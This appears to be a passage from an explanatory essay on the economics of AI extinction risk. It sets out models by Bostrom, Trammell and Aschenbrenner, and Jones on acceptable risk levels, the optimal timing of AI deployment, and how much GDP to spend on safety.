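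People may also get less from each extra year as their lives get longer. Few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and immediate death. Bostrom models this by applying the CRRA formula to quality-adjusted years of life instead of consumption, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health economics research. If both lifespans are certain and future years are not discounted, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to 93 per cent. This curvature is separate from the γ for consumption, and at 0.26 it puts no ceiling on utility.

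The prospect of a longer life also justifies a greater risk for people with fewer years left. If AI would add 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left breaks even at a risk of 67 per cent, and someone with 60 years left breaks even at 25 per cent. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick would benefit from an earlier launch than the young and healthy would, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would make the best launch date earlier.

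### When standing still is dangerous

All these comparisons assume that humanity is safe from extinction if it declines AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to models in which "stagnation is perfectly safe". If dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons already exist, refusing new technology leaves people exposed to them.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction without AI, and that AI would remove this danger if it succeeded. At γ = 2 and v = 6, declining AI has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, while success with unlimited consumption is worth 7. The highest extinction risk worth taking in a single gamble therefore rises from 14.3 per cent to 1 − 5.4/7, or 22.9 per cent.

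The other danger raises the cap only to the extent that AI would reduce it. If AI halved the danger, the cap would be 18.8 per cent. If AI left it unchanged, people would face it either way, and the cap would stay at 14.3 per cent.

For someone who cares about the distant future, AI's effect on the yearly risk of extinction can matter more than its effect on consumption. Suppose a planner discounts the future only because other causes carry a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. At γ = 2, that planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of only 0.7 per cent for a singularity that leaves the yearly risk unchanged. If the singularity also halved the yearly risk to 0.05 per cent, humanity could expect to last twice as long, and the acceptable immediate risk would rise to 50 per cent. If it doubled the yearly risk instead, the planner should refuse it even with no immediate risk.

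### How wealth might reduce the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) set out their argument in full in an earlier version of the paper. They start with a yearly risk of catastrophe that depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if this risk falls towards zero fast enough for its sum over all future years to be finite. If technology stops at a dangerous level, the risk never falls and catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival drops to one half after about 700 years.

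Faster progress can reduce the risk of catastrophe because people spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. If the risk at one level is 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is 9.5 per cent over a century but 4.9 per cent over 50 years. If technology will never become safe, faster progress makes no difference to whether a catastrophe eventually happens.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the curvature of utility to explain why advanced technology should become safer. The value of a life-year rises with consumption, so richer people should be willing to pay more for safety, which the paper calls a "pivot to safety". With γ = 2 and v = 6, giving up a tenth of consumption today is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1.9 percentage points. Once people are ten times richer, giving up a tenth is worthwhile for a reduction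 of 0.16 points. Under log utility, the threshold falls only from 1.8 to 1.3 points.

In their model, a planner chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. At the best choice, the loss from giving up another 1 per cent of consumption equals the gain from the safety it buys. The loss is proportional to c^(1−γ), and the gain is proportional to the yearly risk multiplied by the value of humanity's future. What happens to the risk as consumption grows depends on γ:

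- When γ is above one, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future approaches a fixed level while c^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero. The risk shrinks with it, fast enough that humanity may survive forever.
- When γ is exactly one, the loss stays constant while the value of the future grows in proportion to time. The risk falls like 1/t, where t is the number of years. This is too slow for its sum to be finite, so a catastrophe is certain.
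- When γ is below one, the value of the future grows as fast as the loss, and the risk settles at a constant level above zero.

Long-term survival is therefore possible in this model only if γ is above one, and the yearly risk eventually falls faster the higher γ is. Under the model's illustrative assumptions about technology and 2 per cent growth, the risk eventually halves every 69 years at γ = 3, every 104 years at γ = 2, every 173 years at γ = 1.5 and about every 7,000 years at γ = 1.01.

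People whose utility curves enough to make them refuse large gambles for consumption therefore also have a reason to want growth, because they will spend the proceeds on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner run a simulation with γ = 1.5 and a yearly existential risk of 0.1 per cent today. The risk rises for about 25 years and then falls, which they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar idea about pollution. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden jump of ten years in technology raises this chance by about 0.7 percentage points, so on these numbers the jump would not be worth taking if it carried even a 2 per cent risk.

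The argument applies less well to AI than to technology in general. It concerns progress that speeds up every technology equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that encouraging protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may work better. The danger from AI may also come from creating it, rather than from how long we live with it. In that case, we could avoid the danger by never creating AI, and creating it sooner would only bring the danger forward.

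In a passage from the 2025 version quoted in *Strategy* (2026), by the business newsletter 2PM, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that faster growth raises the risk from new experiments if running more of them at once makes each more dangerous. This limits how fast growth should be, but the safest rate is still above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

The economy can keep growing while AI is delayed. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* agrees that stagnation is dangerous, but describes the decision as a trade-off between risks and leaves open whether to speed up, favour safer technologies or shut AI down. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader cites Wei Dai's argument that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort, so slower growth would give safety researchers more time.

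### Waiting for safer AI

If AI would only raise consumption, people with γ = 2 lose so little by waiting that a year's delay is justified if it lowers the extinction risk from 5 to 4.8 per cent. They lose much more by waiting if AI would also save lives, because people it would have saved die in the meantime.

The next table weighs the benefits lost in a year's delay against the value of a lower risk, with γ at 2 and a 5 per cent risk today:

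| What success brings | Fall in risk that justifies waiting a year |
|---|---|
| Singularity, mortality unchanged | 0.2 points |
| Singularity, mortality halved | 0.6 points |
| 1,400 years of life instead of 40, no discounting | 2.3 points |

In the last case, with a starting risk of 5 per cent, waiting a year makes sense only if safety researchers could remove almost half of that risk during the year.

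Bostrom reaches similar conclusions with more detailed models. When the initial risk is low, he finds it best to launch at once unless safety is improving exceptionally fast. When the risk is higher, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Delays are longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it useless. If the risk starts extremely high and hardly falls, it is best never to launch.

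He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then test that system directly. He therefore favours a policy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

This depends on developers being willing to pause once they have the technology, and on the unfinished system being safe to study. Bostrom also warns that badly designed pauses could backfire, for example by driving development underground or into military projects.

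### Paying to reduce the risk

Money can also make AI safer. Jones took AI development as given in 2025 and asked what share of GDP, s, society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction. The best share satisfies:

s/(1−s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life)

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the probability of extinction, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, that value is about 180 years. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent, so society should spend a little under 2 per cent of GDP.

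That estimate uses deliberately low inputs. In his main case, the risk of extinction after ten years is 1 per cent, and spending could eliminate at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the part that can be eliminated. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

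Such a large sum is worth spending because a 1 per cent chance of losing a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

The result depends on whether spending reduces the risk. Jones ran 10 million simulations that varied the initial risk between 0 and 2 per cent, along with the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

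Actual spending is far lower. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They consider this a great underestimate because it leaves out regulation and work with several aims. But even 1 per cent of American GDP would be nearly $300 billion a year.

AI companies have little reason to close this gap themselves, since most of the people they endanger are neither their owners nor their customers. Jones thinks the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient and asks whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

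### Extinction and separate deaths

Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. In his dynamic model the two are equivalent even when future generations count, because births are proportional to the number of people alive. If a tenth of the population died, every later generation would be a tenth smaller.

Real populations can recover from disasters short of extinction. Suppose a tenth of the population died and annual births soon returned to normal. The loss would fade over time, since the victims would eventually have died anyway. With mortality of 1 per cent and constant utility, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is then 1.5 times as bad as those deaths at a discount rate of 2 per cent, 2.8 times as bad at 0.55 per cent and 11 times as bad at 0.1 per cent.

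People may also care about humanity's survival for reasons that counting lives leaves out. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that adding up people's years of life ignores ordinary people's desire for the world not to end.

If extinction is worse than the model assumes, the acceptable risk falls. At γ = 2, counting extinction as twice as bad lowers the cap on acceptable risk in a single gamble from 14.3 to 7.7 per cent, and the break-even risk for 10 per cent growth with halved mortality from 29 to 17 per cent. Counting it as ten times as bad lowers that break-even risk to 3.9 per cent, less than the model originally allowed for faster growth alone.
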